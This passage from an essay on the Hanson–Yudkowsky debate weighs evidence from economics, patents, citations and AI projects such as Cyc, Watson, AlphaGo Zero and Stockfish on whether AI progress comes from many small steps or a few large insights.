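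McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing the design charts of different technologies with how fast their costs had fallen. They noted that γ would be hard to measure separately. Without such a test, the fit to the usual 20% is at most suggestive, because several combinations of γ and d give the same rate.

### Whole economies

Researchers who study rayon or solar panels have chosen industries that improved greatly, which may not be typical. Growth accounting covers a whole economy instead. Economists take the growth in output and subtract the part that extra labour and capital can explain. Suppose output grows by 4%. If labour grows by 1.5% and earns two-thirds of all income, it accounts for 1 percentage point of that growth. If capital grows by 3% and earns the other third, it accounts for another point. The remaining 2 points are productivity growth.

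Arnold Harberger (1998) found that productivity grows more like mushrooms, which pop up overnight in places that are hard to predict, than like yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise evenly. In any period, a minority of industries made most of the gains while productivity fell in many others, and the leaders often changed from one period to the next.

This concentration need not count against Hanson, because Harberger thought the gains had "1001" different causes. A single powerful idea that every industry could use would look more like yeast, since it would raise productivity everywhere. We would expect mushrooms if firms cut costs in many unrelated ways and some happened to find more of them than others. Industries can therefore differ greatly in their gains even when no single idea explains much of the total.

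Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2019) used records of jobs at private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013 to study which firms produce the growth. They concluded that most of it came from existing firms, and that improvements to these firms' own products mattered more than taking over their competitors' markets. Young firms employed only a modest share of workers. If most growth had come from new firms that replaced old ones with better products, that share would have been larger, and more firms would have gained or lost most of their staff.

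Their conclusion fits Hanson's picture of many small advances but supports it only indirectly, because they inferred the improvements from changes in employment and did not observe the innovations themselves. Who made an improvement is also a poor guide to how much new thinking it took, since an existing firm can have a very large idea. Bell Laboratories, for example, belonged to the American telephone monopoly when it invented the transistor.

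### Openings and complements

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that small steps depend on large ones. He distinguished macroinventions, which are radical ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which improve and adapt existing techniques. He accepted that microinventions are far more common and account for most gains in productivity. But he thought they run into diminishing returns unless another macroinvention gives inventors something new to improve.

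Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the best engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned about two. James Watt's separate condenser, the most famous improvement, roughly halved the fuel an engine needed. That is about 22% of the total gain in logarithmic terms, so other improvements supplied most of it.

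This calculation leaves out Newcomen's own contribution, because the record of fuel use starts with his engine and there was no earlier engine of the kind to compare it with. The solar figures have the same gap, since they begin in 1980 and Bell Laboratories had demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954. Measuring progress from the first working version leaves out the idea that made it work. Enos did measure the arrival of new processes, but he compared each with a process that could already do the job.

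Hanson would not deny any of this, but he argues that a big idea usually needs many small matching ones before it is worth much, and that this makes progress smoother. Newcomen's engine supports him, because for decades it was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was very cheap. Its wider effects came only after a long series of improvements, many of them by people who had never met Newcomen. W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak saw something similar when they simulated the evolution of logic circuits on a computer. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reports that complex designs could not appear in their simulation until designs of intermediate complexity had.

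Mokyr and Hanson can both be right, because a large idea and its complements are all needed for the gain, so either can be credited with nearly all of it. Their disagreement matters more for timing. Yudkowsky's argument depended on a large idea producing gains so quickly that competitors had no time to respond, but with steam they had most of a century.

But the steam engine is less helpful for judging how many large ideas are still missing. Before 1712, nobody could have used the price of horses or the efficiency of windmills to work out how many ideas the steam engine still required. Hanson's evidence shows how a technology improves once it works well enough to be improved, whereas Yudkowsky's figure of ten was an estimate of the discoveries people would need before they could build a mind at all.

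### Is a mind like a factory process?

Hanson argued that intelligence should follow the general pattern partly because it is so broad. Breadth makes progress smoother if people have to improve each ability separately. Suppose a mind performs a hundred equally important tasks. A breakthrough that doubles its performance on one task raises its average by only 1%. But if all hundred tasks depend on one shared procedure, an idea that makes the procedure 20% better could raise the average by 20%. Breadth therefore supports Hanson's argument only if most mental tasks depend on separate parts, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether they do.

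Hanson told AI Impacts that if intelligence has 100,000 pieces, it isn't simple, while if it has ten, it could be, and each piece would then be large. He accepted that someone could explain the past record of small advances by saying that researchers had not yet reached the "mother lode", but he wanted a reason to think that it exists. He suspected that people believe in it because they associate intelligence with brilliant academics such as the mathematician John von Neumann, and assume that such a person must have had five things that were better, not 100,000.

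He may be right about the psychology, but how people came to hold a belief does not show whether it is true. Still, it is fair of him to ask people who expect AI to be different for a reason. When people know little about a new field, it makes sense to start from how other fields developed, and in most of the cases that economists have examined closely, small advances supplied a large part of the measured gain.

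A mind may differ from these technologies because it learns. A better way to learn might help with every subject a mind studies, whereas a better way to cut silicon does not help engineers find a cheaper glass coating. The closest precedents are therefore probably inventions that helped people make other inventions, such as printing and the experimental method, rather than rayon or gasoline. Hanson can give much the same answer as he gave about science, and there are too few such inventions for either man to base a precise estimate on them.

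A mind's parts may also combine differently from a panel's. The costs of a panel's materials add up, so a manufacturer who saves a dollar on glass saves a dollar on the panel. The model of McNerney and colleagues also requires a measure that adds up across components. A mind may instead need all its parts to work, and cost records are a poor guide to such systems.

The speed of innovation could change as well. People made all the small improvements to steam engines and solar panels over decades. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post imagined that the first AI to surpass the best human researcher might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights per week. Its owner could gain a large lead even if every insight was small. Hanson's evidence does not answer this objection because it covers the size of innovations, not how fast a machine could find them.

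The design-complexity model gives a rough idea of how much such speed would help if the AI's research resembled random search. Suppose one team has made a hundred times as many attempts as its competitors on the same technology. With γ equal to 1 and each change affecting three components, its costs would be about 22% of theirs. If each change affected only one component, its costs would be 1% of theirs. In this model, the advantage of searching faster depends on how closely the parts are connected, and if the parts were mostly independent, a team could gain a very large lead through small steps alone.

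## How much of the total value comes from the largest innovations?

The studies of rayon, gasoline and solar panels each followed the costs of one technology. Studies that compare separate inventions seem to contradict Hanson, because they find that a small minority of inventions earns most of the money. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and new companies, and found that the top tenth captured between 48% and 93% of the returns.

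Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the figures for each set.

| What the researchers compared | Number | Measure of value | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents on inventions from Germany | 772 | Surveys and interviews | 88% |
| German patents on inventions from the US | 222 | Surveys and interviews | 81–85% |
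| Bundles of patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | Royalties, 1977–1995 | 84% |
| Bundles licensed by six US universities | 350–466 | Royalties in each year, 1991–1994 | 92–93% |
| Start-ups in two venture capital samples | 383 and 670 | Gain or loss on the investment | 62% and 59% |
| High-technology companies new to the stock market | 110 | Value of the shares in 1995 | 62% |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | Estimated profits | 55% |
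| New drugs of 1980–1984 | 66 | Estimated profits | 48% |

About twelve of Harvard's 118 bundles earned 84% of its royalties. That is close to what the few-insights view predicts for an innovation record.

The figures for the German patents probably understate the concentration. Scherer and his colleagues included only patents whose owners had paid 16,075 marks in renewal fees to keep them for the full term, so most of the worthless ones had already lapsed. The share for drugs may also be too low, because the estimates used the same profit margin for every drug, and the best-selling ones may have had higher margins.

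### The largest inventions of all

Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, studied the most valuable innovations. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.7 from Harvard's licence revenues and two surveys in which Dutch and British patent holders valued their own inventions. An exponent of 0.7 means that if 100 inventions are worth at least $1 million, about 62 are worth at least $2 million and about 38 at least $4 million.

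The formula given earlier for the share of the largest contributions works only when the exponent is above 1. Below 1, the average value tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include something enormous. If the exponent stayed at 0.7 even for the most valuable inventions, the total value of a large sample would on average be only about 3.3 times the value of its largest invention, whether the sample contained a thousand inventions or a million.

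No real distribution can continue like that forever, since an invention can't be worth more than the world economy. Scherer and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, usually fitted their data best, and its tail eventually becomes thinner than a Pareto tail. Silverberg and Verspagen agreed that the data look log-normal overall, but argued that the far end is heavier than a log-normal curve predicts. The disagreement is hard to settle because it concerns the very largest inventions, and any sample contains only a few.

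### Values from share prices

Surveys and licence records cover at most a few thousand inventions. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, used share prices to value about 1.8 million patents that American companies received between 1926 and 2010. For each patent, they took the change in the company's share price from Tuesday, when the US patent office issues patents, to Thursday, and subtracted the change in the whole market. In November 2001, for instance, Amazon received a patent on using electronic shopping carts to recommend products. Its shares rose by 34% in two days, which added $900 million to its value.

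Kogan and colleagues compared days with and without new patents and estimated that patents caused only about 1.5% of the variation in share returns, even just after a patent came out. They therefore attributed a small part of each price movement to the patent and multiplied that part by the company's market value. If a company received several patents on the same day, they divided the result equally among them. They then multiplied it by 2.27, because investors already expected about 56% of applications to succeed, so the price would react only to the remaining 44% of a patent's value.

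The average patent was worth $10.4 million in 1982 prices, and the median patent $3.2 million. The percentiles that Kogan and colleagues give imply that the top tenth of patents held between 37% and 77% of the total value, and probably about 60%.

However, much of this inequality reflects the size of the companies. In dollars, a patent at the 99th percentile was worth roughly 10,000 times as much as one at the 1st percentile, but only about ten times as much when measured as a fraction of its owner's market value. A giant company's minor patent can therefore look more valuable than a small company's major one. Dividing value equally among patents from the same day instead understates the inequality, since it hides any difference between them.

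### Heavy tails from small steps

An invention can be very valuable without containing a very large idea. Scherer and colleagues found that values became very unequal among 110 new companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. They calculated that $1,000 invested in each would have grown to a total of $534,580 by the end of 1995, with three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) making up 39% of it. Their initial search had missed Microsoft, in which $1,000 would have grown to almost $130,000, raising the total by nearly a quarter.

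The gaps between the companies widened gradually. Among those that survived until 1995, the exponent fell from 0.96 at the end of 1987 to 0.47 eight years later. Share prices roughly followed a random walk from month to month. In a random walk, past changes don't predict future ones.

Random changes that compound can produce this kind of inequality by themselves. Suppose 1,024 companies start with equal values, and each year every company has an even chance of growing by half or shrinking by a third. After ten years, we would expect one company to have grown every year and to be worth 58 times its original value. The most valuable tenth of the companies would hold about 47% of the total, nearly the same as for the drugs of the early 1980s. These companies would have had more good years than the others, but none would have had a breakthrough.

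Luck of this kind is probably not the whole explanation. Scherer and colleagues also simulated research projects that had to work technically, then reach the market, then make an adequate profit. The economist Edwin Mansfield had found average chances of 57%, 65% and 74% for these three steps at 16 companies. With chances similar to these and the same potential profit for every project, the top tenth of the simulated projects earned only 24% of the total. From their most detailed simulations, the researchers concluded that the opportunities themselves must be very unequal. This fits the few-insights view better, although a large profit opportunity may only mean that many people want the product.

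### Hanson's citation test

Hanson proposed using citations to test how lumpy AI research is. He thought that even if only machine learning had become lumpy, and only in the previous five years, there should be enough papers to show it.

His proposal relied on a pattern that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano found in 14 disciplines (*Universality of citation distributions*, 2008). Papers from 1999 in developmental biology had an average of about 39 citations each, while those in aerospace engineering had fewer than six. An aerospace paper with 20 citations therefore had about 3.5 times the average for its field, more than a developmental biology paper with 100, which had about 2.6 times. When each paper's citations were divided by its field's average, a single log-normal curve fitted all the disciplines fairly well.

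In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations. He is right about the very top. Radicchi and colleagues list the most-cited paper in each of 20 combinations of discipline and year, and by their figures that paper never received more than 5% of its group's citations and usually received about 1% or less. But on the fitted curve, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of the citations and the top tenth receive about 44%, which it would be odd to call small.

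The cybernetics branch of computer science, with 704 papers from 1999, was the closest of the 14 disciplines to AI. Its citations were exactly as unequal as the common curve predicts. These papers came out long before the methods behind current AI became popular, so we can't tell from them whether machine learning has become lumpier since.

The curves are also consistent with real differences between fields. Radicchi and colleagues' estimates of the spread in each discipline imply that the top tenth of papers receives between 39% and 52% of the citations, depending on the discipline. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether most of these differences were real. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the analysis on a much larger scale. They found that many fields have fairly similar distributions, but that there are too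 many exceptions to justify claiming a universal curve. A field that departs from the curve is therefore less unusual than Hanson assumed.

Nobody appears to have published the comparison he asked for between recent machine learning papers and papers in other fields. He later suggested that patents would be more relevant and asked whether their values are more unequal in computer science. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* describes a 1998 study by Schankerman, who estimated the value of French patents from their owners' decisions to keep renewing them. Values were highly unequal in all four fields studied: drugs, chemicals, mechanical engineering and electronics. However, the study did not cover computer science as a separate field, and its patents dated from 1969 to 1982.

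### What citations measure

Hanson had admitted that citations might reflect only the rank of an advance. Suppose the best paper is worth a thousand typical papers in one field but only ten in another. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper most, the second-best a little less and so on, the two citation curves could be identical.

A weaker version of this seems likely, because patent citations are spread much more evenly than the financial returns from patents. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated tail exponents of 3 to 5 for citations, compared with about 0.7 for returns.

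Citations contain some information about value. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, obtained estimates of the value of 964 inventions and found that the more valuable ones received more citations. Kogan and colleagues found the same when they used share prices to measure value, but give an exception. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in an aircraft's toilet queue. The patent received 21 citations, which put it in the top fifth for its year, but IBM later stopped paying to renew it.

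So citations seem to rank inventions in roughly the right order but greatly understate the differences between them. The common curve may even have little to do with research, since Radicchi and colleagues mention that a similar one describes the votes candidates receive in some elections. An ordinary citation curve in machine learning would therefore be only weak evidence for Hanson. A much more unequal curve would be better evidence against him, because it would have appeared even though citations understate the differences.

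### Jumps in long records

AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, searched records of technical performance for sudden advances. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

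The researchers found 39 large jumps, of which 14 were also robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event could affect several trends. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. On average, such jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend, and 38% in the trends that had any. Small and moderate steps therefore supplied most of the progress, even though the researchers were looking for jumps.

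The 32% depends heavily on how AI Impacts chose the trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched for pictures of abrupt graphs. It collected about ninety suggestions and pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. It describes the resulting rate as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar trends.

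*A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author read about each one and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity, then guessed that closer investigation would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which gives a rate of 8%. This figure is rough, partly because the author relied mostly on encyclopedia articles. A commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 and found large, robust discontinuities in three. Some entries, such as robotics, also cover broad fields, which have more chances to contain a discontinuity.

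The measured size of an innovation depends on which trend researchers expect to continue. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. Against a trend of accelerating growth, which the records of British warships suggested, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Two of the trends concerned AI. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. Neither contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. But AlexNet could be compared with only two earlier years of results, and a ten-year jump is harder to make in a field that is already improving quickly, because it requires more progress.

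### Jumps without great ideas

Katja Grace of AI Impacts described the ten events behind the large robust jumps. A new scientific discovery was central to at least two of them. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, whereas earlier explosives had taken a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin, although physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

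Other jumps had more ordinary causes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces the jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic to a threshold in range. The first aeroplane was already about as fast as the best ocean liners, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Engineers improved both speed and range for years before an aeroplane could cross the ocean. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record liner, so all the earlier gains in speed entered the record at once.

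Other jumps depended on what people wanted to build. The Paris Gun, which the German army used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, while the previous record was around one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one that was so inaccurate and had such a small payload. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

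An important discovery doesn't always produce a jump in progress. AI Impacts looked at American deaths from syphilis after penicillin arrived and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A count of jumps can therefore miss large insights, as well as include jumps that didn't require one.

### Comparing inventions and improving one

The results on patents and costs conflict less than they seem to, partly because the patent studies measure private value, meaning what an invention is worth to its owner. Kogan and colleagues point out that a patent on a minor advance can be worth a lot if it keeps competitors out. But a patent's owner may earn only a small part of what the invention is worth to society. Patents also mostly leave out the general mathematical ideas that Yudkowsky had in mind, such as Pearl's, because theorems can't be patented.

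A patent is also a legal unit, and it may cover one part of an invention or a product that depends on hundreds of other improvements. Scherer and colleagues found value most concentrated among patents, which cover narrow inventions, and least concentrated among drugs, many of which have several patents each. Some of the difference between the top tenth's shares of 93% and 48% may therefore come from what the researchers counted as one innovation.

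But the main difference is that the patent studies compare successes with failures, whereas the cost studies look inside a success. Suppose one of ten technologies produces 90% of the total value and the other nine share the rest equally. By the measure introduced earlier, the effective number of technologies is about 1.2. Now suppose the successful technology owes its value to 81 equally important improvements, and each of the others owes its value to a single idea. All 90 innovations are then equally valuable, so the effective number of innovations is 90. Someone who compared the ten technologies would conclude that one of them produced most of the value, while someone who studied only that technology would find many small improvements.

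Both patterns could apply to building a mind. Choosing between rival designs is like choosing between start-ups, because most may lead nowhere and one may be worth more than all the others combined. Improving the chosen design is more like making solar panels cheaper.

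## Did AI systems built from many hand-made parts beat those built on general methods?

AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of a machine's knowledge and skill people should write piece by piece, and how much the machine should find through a general method. Records from several well-known projects help to compare the two approaches, although most of the figures come from the people who ran the projects.

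### Cyc

Cyc was the largest attempt to build AI from hand-written knowledge. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984, after building Eurisko, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could invent new rules. As Hanson explained in a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture was overrated, and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. He planned for people to enter common sense by hand until Cyc could learn the rest by reading and asking questions.

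Cyc stores its knowledge as statements in formal logic. To record that Bob works as an engineer, someone enters a relation between a symbol for Bob and a symbol for engineers. Another part of the program chains such statements to draw conclusions. Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI. They changed Cyc's code only when new knowledge required it.

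Stephen Wolfram, a software developer who knew Lenat, recalls that Cyc was expected to take a few thousand person-years. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk he gave 22 years into the project, Lenat said it had taken about one thousand so far, and that Cyc was now complete enough to take over more and more of the job of adding knowledge. His company has since claimed that Cyc contains 25 million statements. Cyc found some customers, and people can check its reasoning step by step, which is hard to do with a neural network. But it never became the broad, fast learner that Lenat had hoped for.

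In 2008, Hanson thought that no other source came near Cyc's size and scope. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed. When a commenter asked whether an AI might skip such databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, Hanson answered that programs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before programs able to use ordinary human writing. He was wrong about the order. Language models learned from ordinary writing, and their developers did not need Cyc.

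Yudkowsky had expected Cyc to fail. In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. The chess machine Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc would be left with statements such as "X17 has relation R3 to X52", and he thought it would understand little beyond some simple mathematics. This test may be too strict, since a language model also starts with arbitrary numbers in place of words and learns about them from how people use them. However, a language model has billions of uses to learn from, while Cyc had only what its staff typed in.

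Cyc's failure therefore counts against writing content by hand more than against Lenat's belief that a mind needs a great deal of content. Minsky seems to have shared that belief. Wolfram remembers him doubting Cyc's technical design but considering the project one of the few in AI at the time that made sense.

### Watson

By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or have it in the wrong format. He had a better example in Watson, an IBM computer that had just beaten two human champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* David Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, attributes the win to almost four years of intensive work. Contestants on the show lose money for wrong answers, so Watson had to estimate how likely it was to be right.

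*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes DeepQA, a design that used more than 100 techniques. For each clue, it searched a large store of texts and produced several hundred possible answers. It kept about a hundred of these and looked for evidence for each. More than 50 separate programs then scored the evidence.

For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson might find a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counted shared words would rate Ford and Nixon about equally, but another program, which compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, favoured Nixon because he received the pardon. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, a program that checked dates ruled out the writer Henry David Thoreau, who was born in 1817. The engineers ran the system on old questions with known answers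 and used machine learning to set the weight of each score, rather than setting it by hand.

IBM's previous question-answering system, which four people had developed over six years, got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. The team adopted DeepQA late in 2007. When Watson answered the 70% of clues it was most confident about, it got about 70% of them right by the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. Human winners usually answered only 40% to 50% of the clues, because they had to beat the other contestants to the buzzer, and got 85% to 95% of those right.

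Ferrucci and colleagues described Watson's progress, apart from some early jumps, as "incremental but steady", and reported that no one algorithm dominated. An IBM Research slide showing the successive versions is headed "Incremental Progress". In the 2013 collection, Hanson cites Watson's win as a case of AI succeeding through a better ability to combine many small contributions, and he gives new architectures little credit for recent successes.

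But Watson also needed a new architecture, DeepQA. The team had first spent many months adding published algorithms to a standard design, with little effect. Adding parts improved the results much only after they had overhauled nearly everything. They thought the way they combined techniques mattered far more than any single technique. DeepQA also worked on a different set of questions, from a government-run competition. A few weeks of adaptation raised its accuracy on these from about 35% to over 60%, while two systems built for that competition had scored below 50%.

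The gain can't be divided fairly among the hundred techniques. Ferrucci and colleagues noticed that the effect of any one algorithm changed as they added others that did some of the same work. They measured these effects in more than 5,500 experiments, each of which took about 2,000 hours of processor time, for a total of about 11 million hours. Even this hand-assembled system therefore depended on a lot of compute.

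Progress was slowing by 2010, because the remaining problems were very hard or so specialised that solving one helped answer few clues. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "city" or "maneuver". The 200 most common types covered less than half the clues. A programmer could write special rules for presidents and countries, but thousands of rarer types would remain.

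### Go without human games

DeepMind's designers removed human knowledge from successive versions of their programs for the board game Go.

| Program | What people still supplied | What they had dropped | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | The rules, expert games, hand-made descriptions of positions, a search method | | Beat leading professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules, the symmetries of the board, a search method | Expert games and hand-made descriptions | Over 4,000 Elo after three days of training, and almost 5,200 for an expanded version after 40 days |
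| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules and a search method | The symmetries of the board | A little stronger than the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess) |
| MuZero (2019) | A search method and the legal moves in the current position | The rules for how a move changes the board | About as strong as AlphaZero, and also learned Atari video games |

AlphaGo Zero also replaced two neural networks with one. For each position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds better ones. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

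The World Economic Forum (2017) gives the Elo ratings in the table and puts the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. A player with a 300-point lead has an expected score of about 85%. A player with a 1,500-point lead should lose only about one game in 5,600, though nobody has tested this against people. AlphaGo Zero's rise from just over 4,000 to almost 5,200 came from a larger version of the same algorithm and longer training. A good part of its final strength therefore came from more compute rather than a further idea.

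In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero only "an element of evidence" in his favour, though people sometimes remember him as saying that it refuted Hanson. He cited its simpler design and its better play without human knowledge, and he also made two main points. First, one laboratory had built it largely by itself, while Hanson expected companies to depend on components from a large market of other companies. Second, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without any program improving its own code. In a later podcast, he called AlphaZero strong evidence against Hanson's thesis.

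Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he doubted that finding the last simple tool would let its discoverers overtake the rest of the world. In *How Different AGI Software*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepted that a small, secretive team could sometimes make a large advance in one product, but he thought such advances were rare.

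The comparison with earthquakes deals only with the size of the gain, not with Yudkowsky's observation that the program got better when DeepMind removed the human knowledge. If skill at Go had depended on what players had worked out over centuries, removing that knowledge should have made the program worse, or at least much slower to train. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for Yudkowsky here, but only for games like Go, where the rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can play as many practice games as its owner can afford. In the video game StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) began by imitating human games.

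Hanson had said that two large advances in a row would count for more than one, but AlphaZero and MuZero are poor candidates for the second. They made AlphaGo Zero's method more general but hardly improved on its play at Go, and they came from the same laboratory. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. These models combined a simple existing design with a great deal of compute, and they beat many specialised programs even without extra training for each task. They are a better candidate because they come from a different field. But if most of the gain came from compute, they were not the sort of large research advance Hanson had asked for.

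One reader who leaned towards Hanson in 2017 suggested a different test: whether AI systems would keep getting more capable for many years without getting more complicated. The four Go programs pass this test if we consider only their designs. Computer chess has a longer and more mixed record.

### Chess, one change at a time

Volunteers have spent years improving Stockfish, a free chess program, mostly through small changes. They test each change by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one, which produces a much better record of small improvements than most industries have.

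Chess Engines Diary (2020) reproduces a developer's note that estimates how many Elo points various parts of Stockfish's search were worth. Each estimate came from 20,000 games and had a margin of error of 3 points. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so measuring a change to within 1 point would take about 180,000 games. A project that advances in very small steps therefore needs a lot of computing just to tell which steps are improvements.

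The note also shows how much the value of one part depends on the others. Futility pruning, a rule that cuts short the search of positions that look settled, was now worth about 50 points, up from about 30 a year and a half earlier. According to the fuller text in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020), the code for the rule was the same, although its numerical margins had changed. The developer credited the increase to changes elsewhere in the search.

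Until August 2020, the chess program Stockfish judged positions with a formula that experts had built by hand from chess concepts and then tuned. The developers then added a neural network to judge positions, trained on Stockfish-style evaluations of millions of them. The network was quick to run because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. With draws counted as half a point, it scored 63%, a gain of about 93 Elo points. In a second test with longer games, the gain was 89 points.

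By 2021 Stockfish was at least 400 points stronger than it had been in 2016. If the network added about 90 of these points, the other changes added about 310, or 62 a year. The network was therefore worth about a year and a half of ordinary progress, far less than a ten-year jump by the measure AI Impacts used for other technologies. It was probably the largest single improvement of the period, but it accounted for less than a quarter of the total gain.

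This calculation leaves out later gains that the network made possible. The developers credited much of the 2021 version's accuracy to a larger network and better training, neither of which could have improved a hand-written formula. They trained the network partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built by following AlphaZero's published method. DeepMind's idea had reached its competitors within a few years, as Hanson would have expected.

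Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written formula completely, but the developers continued to use human knowledge of chess. For Stockfish 18, they gave the network extra inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and that version gained up to 46 points over the previous one. In 2026 they removed some of these inputs as redundant and added others that describe pairs of pawns, and Stockfish 19 gained up to another 44 points. Both releases also included other changes, so the gains did not come from the new inputs alone.

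Stockfish is still the strongest chess program, according to its developers. Its strength comes from a combination of a search that people have refined through many small changes, an evaluation learned from hundreds of billions of positions, and some inputs that people chose using their knowledge of chess.

### Simple methods, complicated minds

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that histories like these follow a pattern. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs because it helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and a general method that can use much more computing power eventually wins. The lesson is bitter because the winning method doesn't need the knowledge that researchers spent years building in.

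He gives examples from four fields. In chess and Go, programs that relied on human understanding lost to programs that searched more deeply, and in Go also to programs that learned by playing themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, teams that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and particular shapes, and later replaced them with neural networks that learned what to look for.

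Watson fits Sutton's pattern fairly well, since its many parts beat everything else for a while and then improved more slowly. Stockfish fits less well, because its developers still gain from adding chess knowledge. Sutton gives no figures, and he chose cases where the general method had already won. He also does not say how to tell beforehand which general method will win. Search and learning are broad categories, and many programs that used them achieved little.

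Sutton also writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other people. He argues that they should build in only the methods that can find and store this complexity.

If he is right, a few ideas in the design should be enough to produce a finished mind with many parts. Suppose a competent chess evaluation has to take account of 10,000 patterns. A team that writes them by hand has to discover each one. A team with a good learning method needs the ideas behind that method, enough games and enough compute, and its trained network may still contain all 10,000 patterns. Hanson would then be right that the network has many parts, and Yudkowsky would be right that its designers needed only a few insights.

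However, a learning method may also need many small improvements before it works well. The volunteers who train Stockfish's network have changed its inputs, its size and its training procedure many times. Sutton argues that learning methods, rather than designers, should discover patterns, but his argument is compatible with a learning method that contains many ideas.

### How the two men's predictions fared

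Hanson and Yudkowsky both made predictions during their debate that people can now roughly check. Few were stated in a way that settles the question, and people who have revisited the debate still disagree about whose predictions were more accurate.

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. He also thought AI would probably arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, while Hanson thought brain copies were slightly more likely to come first. AI has since advanced far more than brain copying has. Both men were very uncertain about the timing, so this counts only a little in Yudkowsky's favour.

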